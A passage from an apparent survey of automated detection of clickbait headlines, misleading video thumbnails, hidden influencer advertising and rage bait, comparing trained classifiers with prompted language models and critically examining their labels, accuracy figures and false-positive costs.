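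The errors that the LLMs made under many different prompts fall into two groups. The LLMs flagged factual headlines with dramatic content, such as one reporting that five American soldiers had been killed in Iraq within 24 hours. They also missed sober headlines that leave out information, such as one that translates as "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing", which never identifies the man. The LLMs' labels depended on tone, while the volunteers also considered what was missing. A platform that used these models to demote posts would suppress some reports of deaths and leave up the quieter clickbait.

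### Trained classifiers against prompted models

Researchers can also get labels by generating the clickbait themselves. For *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o real news headlines and told it to rewrite them with one or more of ten tactics, such as withholding information, exaggerating or asking a provocative question. "Meta AI spending plans cause share price slump" became "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?" Because the researchers know which tactics each rewrite uses, they can also train a classifier to name the tactic, which would show a writer or moderator why a headline was flagged.

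A fine-tuned BERT model detected the rewritten headlines with an F1 score of 0.91, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.40 and 0.47. The comparison is doubtful because the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of BERT's test items were clickbait, but only 11 to 16 percent of the LLMs' items. The LLM figures may count each of the ten tactics separately. A headline that uses one or two tactics would then produce a share in about that range.

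Another problem with BERT's high score is that GPT-4o generated all the clickbait. In both examples that Nofar and colleagues print, the original uses sentence case and the rewritten version capitalises nearly every word. A classifier could learn that capitalisation, or phrases GPT-4o often uses, and do well without recognising any tactic. Labelling by publisher has the same fault, since a classifier can learn to recognise the source instead of the clickbait.

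The table shows the best F1 score of each kind in the four studies.

| Headlines | Best trained classifier | Best prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|
| English, mixed collections (Michaluk and colleagues) | 0.91 | 0.84 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Spanish tweets (Mordecki and colleagues) | 0.84 | 0.37 (GPT-4) |
| Croatian news (Anđelić and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.73 (Mistral 7B) |
| Headlines rewritten by GPT-4o (Nofar and colleagues) | 0.91 | 0.47 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

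Trained classifiers won all four comparisons, but they had always trained on headlines labelled by the same people or process as the test headlines. The English study's ready-made RoBERTa-type model, which had no such training, only tied with Gemini 3 Flash. Trained classifiers may therefore lead mostly because they learn what a particular group of labellers counts as clickbait. The LLMs in these tests are also older than today's leading models, which may follow a written definition more reliably.

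An LLM can also answer the headline instead of judging it, a task called clickbait spoiling. The program receives the headline and the article and writes one sentence supplying the missing fact, so a reader who sees "Do you know which player moved for a record fee?" also sees the player's name. TA1C included this task, with 500 tweets for which people had written spoilers. Díaz Cerecetto and Paiva found that an LLM did better with the whole article than with passages picked by a search program, because the search often missed the passage with the answer. Their final system had a fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash write six candidate spoilers and a second copy of Gemini choose among them. It came first on BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches a human spoiler. González-Barba and colleagues report that human judges gave the highest marks for accuracy and completeness, 3.88 out of 5, to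 a team that prompted Claude Sonnet 4 with a few examples. Spoiling leaves the post in place and needs no threshold, so a mistake harms the publisher less than a wrongful demotion would. But a wrong spoiler misinforms the reader, and a correct one may still lose an honest publisher a visit.

### Videos and their channels

On YouTube, the thumbnail can mislead even if the title is accurate. The largest hand-labelled collection so far, YTClickbait21K by Islam, Jubaer and colleagues, contains 21,238 videos from 40 channels in 29 countries. Three people labelled each video, and 45 percent of the videos were labelled clickbait. Fleiss' kappa was 0.65, which implies that a pair of labellers agreed on about 83 percent of the videos on average and that all three agreed on about 74 percent. The labellers split two to one on the rest, roughly 5,500 videos. They rated their confidence at 4.79 out of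 5 on average, so in many of these splits, labellers on both sides felt sure.

The paper reports no classifier results, but anyone who trains a classifier on these videos could easily repeat the mistake of the headline studies. Channels such as BBC News and Reuters have mostly legitimate videos, while MrBeast and Bright Side have a much higher share of clickbait. The labellers also saw the channel's name, and their guidelines told them to consider whether its history suggested a pattern of deception. Suppose that all channels have the same number of videos, and that half of the channels are 85 percent clickbait and the other half 6 percent, which matches the overall share. A program that only recognises the channel, from its logo or thumbnail style, would then be right about 90 percent of the time. To rule this out, a researcher would have to test on channels that are not in the training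 data.

*BanClickThumb* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) labelled 7,147 Bengali videos for clickbait by title and thumbnail. At least three people judged each video, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.83 and 0.93. A fine-tuned transformer that used only the title was 82 percent accurate. The best thumbnail-only classifier was 68 percent accurate, compared with 58 percent for always answering "not clickbait". Combining title and thumbnail raised accuracy to 84 percent. That gain is about 29 of the 1,430 test videos and comes from the best of 27 combinations, so part of it is probably luck.

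The 82 percent is lower than the 99 percent that a classifier of the same type had reached earlier on the titles of BaitBuster-Bangla, a collection of 253,070 Bengali YouTube videos. But according to Islam, Jubaer and colleagues, people had labelled only about 10,000 of those videos, and software or AI had labelled the rest. If the test used labels made by software or AI, the 99 percent mainly measures how well the classifier reproduces another program's labels.

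In the Bengali study, the labellers had to judge whether a video delivered what its title and thumbnail promised, but the classifier had only the title and thumbnail. Its errors show the limits of this approach. It wrongly flagged a football report that called the weather an opponent, and a tutorial on downloading a national identity card, because the thumbnail had large, colourful text and a presenter holding up the card. It passed a sensational video about India's Rafale fighter jets, whose thumbnail looked like a professional documentary's and whose title mocked the hype with a slang word.

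### Comparing a thumbnail with its video

Naveed, Pervez and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Clicks from Baits*, built a system that does use the video. They collected test videos from Brazil, Indonesia, Italy, Mexico, Pakistan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, using VPNs to search as if from each country. They searched for popular terms and for single characters such as ".", which had turned up many misleading thumbnails in Pakistan, and also followed YouTube's recommendations. After exclusions, 1,359 of the 2,843 videos had misleading thumbnails.

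The system first uses a model to write a scene-by-scene description of each video, covering actions, visuals and emotions. Gemini 1.5 Flash could process the video directly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 20 evenly spaced frames, about one every 30 seconds for a ten-minute video. For the GPT models, the researchers generated the descriptions with software from Twelve Labs, a video-analysis company that gave them free credits. The system then downloads the subtitles and translates them into English if necessary. It ignores the title because the researchers rarely found deceptive titles.

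The prompt contains the thumbnail, the description and the subtitles, along with a definition of a misleading thumbnail and instructions for comparing the thumbnail with the content. If the thumbnail shows a stack of banknotes and the words "I made $10,000 in one day!" but the subtitles are about earning $500 in a week, the model should answer "Misleading" and explain why. In the most elaborate version, the system also searches the collection for the two videos with the most similar descriptions, one with a misleading thumbnail and one without, and adds them to the prompt as worked examples.

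The table gives each model's best accuracy. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o date from 2024.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion weights) | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion weights) | 67.3% |

The models were not all tested on the same videos. Gemini's safety filters blocked about a quarter of them, leaving 2,135, while Claude processed 2,759. The video descriptions also differed, so a model's score partly reflects the program that wrote them. Gemini caught 97.8 percent of the misleading thumbnails but also flagged 28.5 percent of the honest ones.

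All the models had trouble with thumbnails that promised a full film or episode when the video was only a slideshow or had an unrelated voice-over. This may be because a model given only a text summary or 20 frames has little to go on, since stills look much the same in a slideshow as in the film itself. The models also made errors with celebrities. GPT-4o failed to recognise Lionel Messi in a fabricated thumbnail, and Gemini misjudged one that showed Angelina Jolie. A model that doesn't recognise the person in a thumbnail can't tell that the video is about somebody else.

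Accuracy also varied by country. With no examples in the prompt, Claude exceeded 93 percent in some countries but reached only about 80 percent in Italy, Brazil and Pakistan, where some thumbnails placed local film stars and cricketers in invented dramas. Adding the two most similar videos to the prompt as examples cut the gap between the best and worst countries from over 13 points to under 3, and every country passed 90 percent. Some of this improvement may come from near-duplicates, because a similar video from the same channel can reveal the correct label. Naveed and colleagues don't report a test that excludes a channel's other videos from the examples.

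### Why 93.8 percent is probably too high

Naveed and colleagues had two trained people label every video and dropped those on which they disagreed, so the models were never trained or tested on the disputed videos. The labellers' kappa of 0.963 on a balanced set means that they disagreed on only about 2 percent of the videos, whereas the three labellers of YTClickbait21K split on about a quarter of theirs. The difference suggests that Naveed and colleagues had collected mostly clear cases to begin with. They were looking for 200 misleading and 200 honest thumbnails per country, and a search like that tends to find blatant examples. One thumbnail showed a cobra made from a banana and a snail dressed as Spider-Man, neither of which appeared in the video.

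The study's own experiments support this. Claude was 87.8 percent accurate with only the thumbnail, and 89.2 percent accurate when it also had the description and subtitles but no examples in the prompt. Comparing the thumbnail with the content, which is the point of the system, therefore added little accuracy on this collection, although it raised recall from 80 to 84 percent. Most of the misleading thumbnails evidently looked misleading even without the video's content. An honest video with a garish thumbnail, like the Bengali identity-card tutorial, would be a much harder test.

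The advantage nearly disappeared on videos that another team had collected. CHECKER, a specialised classifier from 2021, had an F1 score of 0.715 on its own 197 test videos, and Claude with retrieved examples scored 0.723 on them. Naveed and colleagues reasonably present this as a win for a system that needed no training, but its score fell from above 90 percent on one team's labels to about 0.72 on another's.

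Five volunteers each judged 50 thumbnails from the same subtitles and written description that the models received. They were right 71.6 percent of the time, worse than most of the models. Claude may be better at this task, but the volunteers hadn't had the two labellers' training, so they may also have had a different idea of what counts as misleading. Ordinary viewers and video makers haven't had that training either.

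### What it would mean for YouTube

YouTube's rules forbid misleading thumbnails, and the company uses both user reports and machine learning to find them. Naveed and colleagues checked their collection over seven weeks and found that 65 videos had disappeared, at most 5 percent of those with misleading thumbnails. The misleading videos had been online for 442 days on average. The researchers conclude that enforcement is inefficient, but they don't say who removed the 65 videos, and creators may have deleted some of them. The count also excludes penalties short of removal, such as showing a video to fewer people.

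YouTube could afford to run the system on every upload. Describing and classifying one video cost about 4.2 cents with Claude and 1.6 cents with Gemini. At 20 million uploads a day, that is about $25 million a month with Claude, or 0.5 percent of YouTube's estimated revenue, and $10 million with Gemini, or 0.2 percent. The GPT versions would cost over ten times as much as Claude, almost entirely because Twelve Labs charges 44 cents to describe a video. LLM prices have been falling.

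False positives would be a bigger problem. Claude correctly passed 93.1 percent of honest thumbnails (its specificity) and wrongly flagged the other 6.9 percent. If nearly all of the 20 million daily uploads are honest, it would wrongly flag up to about 1.4 million videos a day. If 5 percent of uploads had misleading thumbnails, Claude would catch about 940,000 of them and wrongly flag about 1.3 million other videos, so only 42 percent of its flags would be correct. The actual number of wrong flags could be lower, since many uploads use a thumbnail taken straight from the video, which is unlikely to mislead. It could also be higher, because real uploads include borderline cases that the test lacked.

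Naveed and colleagues suggest that people review every flagged thumbnail before the platform acts. Their labellers needed six to seven minutes per video. At that speed, reviewing 2.25 million flags a day would take about 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts, seven days a week. The system returns a label rather than a score, so YouTube could not reduce the number of flags by raising a threshold. It could instead run the system only on videos that are starting to attract a large audience. There are far fewer of these videos, and their misleading thumbnails do the most harm.

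## Finding advertising that is not disclosed

A viewer can compare a thumbnail with its video but can't see whether a creator was paid for a post. Creators who hide a payment won't label the post for researchers, while those who follow the rules label theirs with hashtags such as #ad or a platform's "paid partnership" notice. Researchers therefore have thousands of confirmed adverts, but all of them are disclosed, and the adverts they want to find are unmarked among ordinary posts.

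### Learning from the adverts that creators disclosed

Researchers usually collect posts with an advertising disclosure and a similar number without one, then delete the disclosures so that the classifier can't rely on them. They train the classifier to tell the two groups apart, run it on the remaining posts without a disclosure, and check a sample by hand. Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled examples, because the posts without a disclosure include both advertisements and ordinary posts.

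Some of the undisclosed posts in the training data are hidden adverts, so the training teaches the classifier that they are ordinary. This does little harm if creators disclose every kind of advert at the same rate, c, because then

P(disclosed | post) = c × P(advert | post)

Suppose that 60 percent of posts with a certain wording are adverts, and that creators disclose a quarter of all adverts. The classifier learns a score of 0.15 for that wording. Every score is too low by the same factor, so the posts stay in the right order, and dividing by c, the disclosed share of 0.25, recovers the 0.60.

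In practice the disclosure rate probably varies. A car maker's contract may require disclosure, while a small cosmetics firm that sends out free lipsticks may never mention it. If creators disclose 80 percent of car adverts and 2 percent of lipstick adverts, a car post with a 10 percent chance of being an advert scores 0.08, and a lipstick post with a 60 percent chance scores 0.012. The lipstick post is more likely to be an advert but ranks lower, so no single threshold can flag it without also flagging the car post.

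Test scores can mislead for a similar reason. If a test treats every undisclosed post as ordinary, each hidden advert the classifier correctly flags counts as a false positive and lowers its measured precision, while measured recall covers only disclosed adverts.

Zarei, Ibosiola and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising and Detecting Sponsored Influencer Posts on Instagram*, trained a neural network on about 7,000 posts with hashtags such as #ad and 7,000 without, also using the number of likes and the creator's profile. It was 89 percent accurate, but the paper does not mention deleting the hashtags before training, so part of that accuracy may come from detecting the hashtags themselves. The network classed 17.7 percent of the other posts without such hashtags, about 3,800 posts, as hidden adverts. The researchers checked half of these by hand, confirmed that 81 percent promoted products,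 rejected 11 percent and could not decide on 8 percent.

If the half of the flagged posts that the researchers checked by hand is typical, about 14 percent of the undisclosed posts were promotional. The check covered only flagged posts, so it doesn't measure how many adverts the network missed. It also confirmed only that posts were promotional, not that anyone was paid, and people sometimes promote things for free. The researchers found the accounts by searching for advertising hashtags, so the study left out creators who never disclose anything.

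### When hidden adverts look different

Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Loop*, tested how well the method carries over to hidden adverts. They collected posts by 100 American influencers, creators with large followings whom companies pay to promote products. They trained two classifiers on disclosed adverts from before 2022, with the hashtags deleted, and also prompted GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. For the test, four people labelled 1,283 posts from 2022, judging 599 to be hidden adverts and 55 to be disclosed ones. The table's shares for disclosed adverts and ordinary posts are derived from the study's published scores.

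| Classifier | Disclosed adverts found | Hidden adverts found | Ordinary posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on disclosed adverts | 91% | 11% | 3% |
| Logistic regression on word counts, trained on disclosed adverts | 89% | 29% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 98% | 89% | 48% |

BERT recognised nearly all the disclosed adverts without their hashtags but missed nine in ten of the hidden ones, so the two kinds must have differed a great deal in wording. GPT-3.5 had not been trained to treat undisclosed posts as ordinary, but it flagged almost half of the ordinary posts, partly because the researchers had told it to choose "sponsored" when unsure. If one in eight undisclosed posts were a hidden advert, only about a fifth of the undisclosed posts it flagged would be adverts.

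The same method did much better in a larger study, *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2024), which covers more than a million posts by 400 influencers in four countries. The researchers trained a separate multilingual BERT for each country. The precision and recall in the table measure only how well these models distinguished disclosed adverts from posts without a disclosure.

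| Country | Precision | Recall | Posts disclosed as adverts | Posts classed as hidden adverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.89 | 0.90 | 2.2% | 12.3% |
| Germany | 0.93 | 0.84 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| Netherlands | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.2% | 15.4% |
| United States | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.9% | 13.4% |

Law students then labelled 1,210 of the American posts. Of the 224 they judged to be hidden adverts, the classifier found 151, or 67 percent. The American posts seem to come from the same collection as those in the 2023 study, where BERT found 11 percent. The earlier test used only posts newer than the training data, and different people labelled them, which may explain part of the difference.

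However, the 67 percent doesn't fit the study's own totals. The students judged about 37 percent of the undisclosed posts they reviewed to be adverts. At that rate, a classifier that found two-thirds of the adverts would have flagged at least 25 percent of all undisclosed American posts, but the study's classifier flagged about 14 percent. Either the students' sample contained unusually many adverts, or the classifier found a smaller share of them in the full collection.

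The researchers credit Germany's high disclosure rate to its strict courts. That seems right, but disclosure is also a less reliable label for advertising there. Some lower courts had even held that influencers should tag every post, so some German posts with a notice were probably not adverts.

The study also compared engagement, measured as likes plus comments. Disclosed adverts averaged 56,300 and hidden ones 52,000, while ordinary posts averaged more than either. Bertaglia and colleagues conclude that audiences react to the advert, not to the disclosure. In Germany and the United States, however, hidden adverts got more engagement than disclosed ones. The ordinary posts also include any hidden adverts that the classifier missed.

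### Searching for the traces of a deal

Affiliate marketing, in which the creator earns a commission on each sale, is easier to find because it needs a link or a discount code. In *Across Platforms and Languages*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2024) searched for combinations of words that refer to these links and codes in 292,315 Instagram, YouTube and TikTok posts by 150 influencers whom Dutch law requires to register with the media regulator. They found 13,917 affiliate posts, and a hand check of a tenth of them found two false positives. Creators had disclosed only about 10 percent of the affiliate posts.

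This is stronger evidence of non-disclosure than a classifier's estimate, because the rule isn't trained on disclosed adverts. But it can't detect creators who receive a fee or a free holiday and post no code. The disclosures were often inadequate too. Dutch advertising rules require the notice at the start of the text, which the researchers took to mean the first five words, and almost no notice on English-language YouTube met that standard.

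Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Computational studies in influencer marketing*, reviewed 69 studies and found a trade-off. Fixed rules are accurate but can't include every cue, while machine learning covers more cases but is harder to explain. They could not obtain the datasets of 73 percent of the studies, so other researchers usually can't check the published detection rates.

### Language models, images and video

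Newer LLMs are better at this task than GPT-3.5 was. Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, tested small models on 1,143 Instagram posts by Dutch influencers, after deleting the disclosures. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached an F1 score of 0.93 when the prompt included the Dutch advertising code, but over half of the posts were disclosed adverts. Among the 551 posts that had no proper disclosure, the model found about 118 of the 127 hidden adverts and wrongly flagged about 51 of the 424 ordinary posts, a precision of about 70 percent. Its F1 score was 0.80 on 95 posts that had divided the expert labellers or left them unsure.

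Including more legal text in the prompt did not reliably help the models. GPT-5 nano found 87 percent of hidden adverts when the prompt only named the code, and 76 percent when it contained the full text with explanations. The models also had to justify each decision. A legal scholar on the team compared a few of these justifications to the work of a rather poor first-year law student. Without the legal text, the models sometimes cited rules that don't exist. A regulator that relied on such a justification could lose a case even if the post was an advert.

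People can also label hidden adverts directly, which avoids training on disclosed ones. For *CHASM*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,992 posts from RedNote, a Chinese social platform, excluding any labelled as advertising. Students judged 612, or 12.3 percent, to be covert adverts. Another 1,127, such as accounts of shopping trips, mentioned products without advertising them.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, found 84 percent of the covert adverts, but only 46 percent of its flags were correct. Part of the problem was that the prompt asked whether a post contained persuasion to buy, which can also be true of a happy customer's post. A longer prompt with the students' criteria barely raised precision and cut recall to 67 percent. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5, a much smaller open model, on the students' labels gave a precision of 78 percent and a recall of 73 percent.

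The fine-tuned model did clearly worse without the images, and also without the comments. Some sellers leave the product's name out of the post, then reply to a comment with an invitation to message them privately. Such a post may be recognisable as an advert only after people respond, so a classifier that runs once, when the post appears, will miss it.

SponsorBlock is a browser extension that skips sponsored passages in YouTube videos. Viewers mark where each passage starts and ends, which provides labels that don't depend on creators. Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues (2026), in *ChildSafeAds Shared Task 2026*, used these marks to find 3,360 videos likely to reach children or teenagers. YouTube's "Includes paid promotion" label was missing from 45.5 percent of them, but many of their creators name the sponsor aloud. GPT-5.4, which labelled the videos, found no disclosure of any kind in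 about 15 percent.

Even that figure depends on which model labels the videos. In a subset of 504 videos, GPT-5.4 labelled the disclosure inadequate in 118, and a second model, GPT-5.6-luna, gave the same label to only 20 of those. The collection contains no videos without sponsorship, so it can't be used to measure false positives. Viewers can mark only the sponsorship they notice, so a separate sales pitch is more likely to be marked than a product standing on the kitchen counter.

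### Gifts, own products and sincere praise

Studies define sponsorship differently. *Closing the Loop* counts a free product as payment, as the FTC does, while *CHASM* defines profit narrowly as money. Gifts are also a problem for classifiers trained on disclosed posts. Bertaglia and colleagues suggest that "paid partnership" implies money, so creators who receive goods may not use the notice. The disclosed adverts would then include few posts about gifts, and a classifier would learn to treat such posts as ordinary.

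In *Closing the Loop*, labellers counted a creator's own merchandise as sponsored, but not a creator's own podcast or YouTube channel. A classifier trained on such labels would flag a potter who posts a photograph of her mugs with a price, along with people who hide a sponsorship contract, even though her followers already know that she profits. By contrast, a creator who earns a commission on a tent through an affiliate link has a duty to disclose it, even if she sincerely loves the tent.

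Sincere, unpaid praise is the hardest case, because fans use the same words as advertisers. In the Dutch collection that Gui and colleagues used to test LLMs, 94 percent of hidden adverts tagged another account, compared with 13 percent of ordinary posts. Tagging a brand is therefore strong evidence of sponsorship, but a classifier that relies on it is also more likely to flag customers who tag brands out of enthusiasm. The RedNote criteria include a focus on one brand, few mentions of drawbacks and information on where to buy. Someone recommending a favourite bakery to friends could meet all three.

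People have trouble with these cases too. In *Closing the Loop*, two legal experts agreed on 76.5 percent of 200 posts, only moderately more than chance would produce. Seven people who labelled the same posts, including those two experts, were unanimous on less than half. Showing labellers GPT's explanations raised agreement among them, but it also moved their answers towards GPT's. Four of them labelled the posts both with and without the explanations, and their majority verdict matched GPT's on 87 percent of posts with them and 78.5 percent without. Two Dutch experts agreed on 93 percent of posts after setting aside the tenth that they found uncertain.

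The trained labellers in these studies saw no contracts or bank transfers, so they had to judge which posts were hidden adverts. The published error rates therefore measure how closely a classifier matches their judgement.

### What a false accusation costs

A wrongly accused creator may lose reach, face an investigation or have a payment withheld, and followers who believe the accusation may stop trusting the creator's later recommendations. The accusation is also hard to disprove, because a receipt shows that the creator bought the product but not that the company never paid for the post. The fine-tuned model on RedNote correctly flagged about 3.6 undisclosed adverts for each ordinary post it flagged by mistake. By the threshold rule, acting on all its flags is better than doing nothing only if a false accusation is less than about 3.6 times as bad as a missed advert. For GPT-4o, a false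 accusation would have to be less bad than a missed advert. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a person review every case before any penalty and that creators have a clear way to respond.

Regulators use these tools mainly to decide where to look. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority monitors influencers partly with automated techniques developed by its own data unit, according to Bertaglia and colleagues. The 2025 study of legal explanations, co-written by a member of the Dutch advertising self-regulator, reports that commercial keyword filters usually let through some posts that contain no advertising, which experts then spend time reading. A classifier with 70 percent precision would save much of that time, and the 30 percent of posts it flagged wrongly would harm nobody if an expert dismissed them.

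Before accusing a creator of hiding an advert, a platform could ask, "This looks like an advert. Did you receive anything for it?" An honest creator could answer in a few seconds, and a false answer would give a regulator something to check. TikTok instead leaves disclosure to creators. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the platform, found videos with thousands of views in which creators mentioned a brand partnership and TikTok took no visible action. TikTok would hardly need a classifier to find those videos, since the creators mentioned the partnership themselves.

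## Tests on rage bait

Platforms would learn little by asking creators whether they posted something to annoy people, so researchers have to guess at the poster's aim or measure something easier to observe, such as insults or political slant. Qi and colleagues at the University of Tokyo ran the most detailed test, a 2026 study of Japanese posts on X.

### A detector for Japanese posts

The researchers began with a 1 percent sample of Japanese activity on X from October 2022 to June 2023. They removed advertisements and prize draws and kept only posts of at least 20 characters that had attracted some attention, which left about 5.8 million. They asked GPT-5.4 mini whether a post seemed intended to provoke readers and whether it was likely to anger or disgust them. The model labelled 822 of 20,000 random posts, or 4.11 percent, as rage bait.

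The 822 posts were too few to train a reliable detector, so the researchers combined them with an equal number of others to train a rough one, which was 74 percent accurate on a small balanced test. They used it to score the remaining posts and took 30,000 that scored high and had a lot of engagement. GPT-5.4 mini labelled 8,747 of these, or 29 percent, as rage bait. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 9,279 rage-bait posts in total. They added the same number of other posts, making 18,558, and set 2,000 aside for testing.

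Six Japanese BERT-type models, fine-tuned on the rest, were 79.7 to 83.4 percent accurate. Combining the votes of the best three raised accuracy to 84.05 percent. That was only 13 more correct classifications out of 2,000 posts than the best single model, so the choice of model made little difference.

"Right" here means that the detector gave the same label as GPT-5.4 mini, which agreed only moderately with the study's two crowdworkers (a kappa of about 0.50). Qi and colleagues don't report how often the detector agrees with people, but their figures allow an estimate. The detector matches GPT-5.4 mini on 84 percent of posts, and GPT-5.4 mini matches a person on 75 percent. If these disagreements are independent, the detector matches a person on 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.25, or 67 percent of posts. The second product covers posts on which the detector and the person both differ from GPT-5.4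 mini and so agree with each other. Guessing would score 50 percent. The true figure is probably higher than the estimate, because posts on which the detector differs from GPT-5.4 mini are likely to be ones that people also dispute.

The detector's only input is the text of a single post, but a lot of rage bait is video. The University of Virginia's *Q&A* (2025) gives the example of someone "cleaning" a sink with whole bottles of bleach, Pine-Sol and dish soap. The detector could miss such a video if its caption were polite.

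### Blunt criticism and political speech

Qi and colleagues print six posts that GPT-5.4 mini and both crowdworkers labelled the same way, so these should be clear cases. The writer of one rage-bait post says they used to get angry at people who trust government announcements and call others anti-vaccine, but now just think that "fools remain fools for life". Another says almost nobody is decent and many people are filth. The ordinary posts include the complaint about a politician's lenient punishment, a warning that a popular kitchen appliance is a nuisance to wash, and a plea not to tell people in mental distress that they have a personality problem.

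The rage-bait posts mostly express contempt for a broad group of people, while the ordinary posts criticise a decision, a product or a way of behaving. A classifier could learn that difference, but people can express contempt without trying to provoke anyone. The person who called people filth may have had a terrible week and meant it. A widow who writes that drunk drivers are scum insults a group and may anger some of its members, but her post isn't bait.

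These mistakes probably affect political speech most. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of each post was about each of 25 topics. Four topics (party politics, vaccines and infectious diseases, gender and discrimination, and personal conflict and moral condemnation) made up 52 percent of the content of flagged posts and 15 percent of the content of other posts. The detector flagged 7.6 percent of the posts in this analysis. These figures imply that it flagged about 23 percent of the material on the four topics and 4 percent of everything else.

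Some of that difference must be real, since politics is a good subject for provoking people. But if the detector's precision is about 55 percent, as expected from the theory of rare content, and its wrong flags are spread across topics like its correct ones, it flags about 12 percent of legitimate posts on the four topics and 2 percent elsewhere. Nobody has checked this by having people label a sample of flagged posts topic by topic. The words most typical of flagged posts include "women", "vaccine", "discrimination" and "LGBT", which is worrying because people also need these words to report discrimination or ask about a vaccine.

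### Replies, quotes and anger

Flagged posts gained replies and quotes faster than other posts by accounts of similar size, and the gap lasted for several days. They gained reposts only slightly faster, and likes at about the same rate. Qi and colleagues then used two more classifiers to sort the replies and quotes by sentiment and emotion, though one response can express several emotions.

| Share of responses that express | Replies to flagged posts | Replies to other posts | Quotes of flagged posts | Quotes of other posts |
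|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 52% | 21% | 63% | 23% |
| Anger | 27% | 4% | 36% | 6% |
| Disgust | 57% | 19% | 69% | 21% |
| Joy | 49% | 82% | 43% | 83% |

The researchers take this as evidence that the detector has found a real category of deliberate provocation. The gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers had asked GPT-5.4 mini whether each post was likely to cause anger or disgust. A detector trained on the answers will pick posts that get angry replies, whether or not their authors meant to provoke. Political posts also tend to draw anger, and the study doesn't compare flagged and unflagged posts on the same topic.

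An angry reply may not be aimed at the poster. If someone writes that a minister is a disgrace and a follower replies "Disgusting, he should resign", the follower is agreeing with the poster. Almost half of the replies to flagged posts were positive overall, so many of the people who replied evidently didn't feel provoked.

### Rage bait in news headlines

In *Emotion Sells* (2025), Shin, DeFelice and Kim had people rather than a classifier sort headlines that 95 US news outlets had posted on Facebook. Corfman's *Clickbait costs you readers* dates the headlines to October 2021 and says they concern vaccination and employment. Corfman reports nearly 500 headlines, while Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point* reports 568. About 18 percent were rage bait and 14 percent were "information bait", which withholds details to arouse curiosity. The 18 percent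 can't be compared with the 4.11 percent on Japanese X because Shin and colleagues chose two contentious subjects at the height of a pandemic.

Rage-bait headlines were nearly three times as likely to be shared as ordinary ones, and they drew more comments and angry reactions. Information bait got less engagement than ordinary headlines, so a classifier trained to catch curiosity gaps would miss the kind of bait that spreads best. But the sample contained only about 100 rage-bait headlines, and outlets that use rage bait may simply have more active followers.

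The coders looked for mockery, insults and other cues to outrage in the wording. One headline that drew a strong response had no mockery or insults. It said that a government mandate had coerced a mother into taking the COVID vaccine that killed her. Whether it is rage bait depends on whether the story is true and fairly told, since an accurate report of a scandal should make people angry.

Digital-born and conservative outlets used more rage bait than other outlets, but there was no such difference for information bait. A platform that demoted rage bait by this definition would reduce the reach of conservative outlets more than that of liberal ones, even if it made no mistakes. Those outlets could not tell this apart from political bias.

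### Stand-ins for rage bait

Much of what the press calls research on rage bait measures something else. For example, 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) covers *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which measured whether posts clashed with users' values. A post can clash with someone's values without being meant to provoke anger, as when a vegetarian sees a photograph of a rib of beef that a butcher posted only to sell it.

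Another stand-in for rage bait is the anger that a post expresses. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) used this measure, along with hostility to the other political side, to study Twitter's feed. It captures the author's apparent mood, but a rage baiter can infuriate readers while staying calm, and someone angry about a cancelled train may not care whether anybody replies.

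Toxicity classifiers score rudeness. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X's feed, counts toxic posts this way. *Lost in Moderation*, by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), quotes a widely used definition of a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one "likely to make you leave a discussion". Rage bait works only if people stay and argue, so an insult that drives everyone away is poor bait, even though it is toxic. The remark about people who call themselves neither right-wing nor left-wing is good bait and barely rude.

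In their comparison, Maggini and colleagues describe hyperpartisan news as misleading coverage of real events with a strong partisan slant. Unlike rage bait, it may please its readers by confirming what they think. Rage bait can also be nonpartisan, as with the man who scrubs his steak with dish soap.

That comparison is still the best available guide to whether a service should fine-tune a rage-bait classifier or prompt a model. The Japanese study can't be used for this because GPT-5.4 mini supplied the labels, so that model would score close to 100 percent against them. Maggini and colleagues tested small text-generating models from 2024, and fine-tuning beat every kind of prompt in 28 of 33 cases. The gap was widest for political leaning, where Llama 3.1 had an average F1 score of about 0.42 when prompted and 0.79 after fine-tuning.

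Adding a written definition to the prompt helped when the definition matched the labels. One raised Llama's F1 score on hyperpartisan news from 0.68 to 0.74. But an expert's definition of fake news lowered Qwen2.5's score on Spanish articles by 0.275, possibly because the criteria the model used without it were closer to the labellers' own. A service that wrote a careful definition of rage bait would also need labellers to work from it, and even then two of them might disagree on a fifth of posts.

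### Whose speech toxicity classifiers flag

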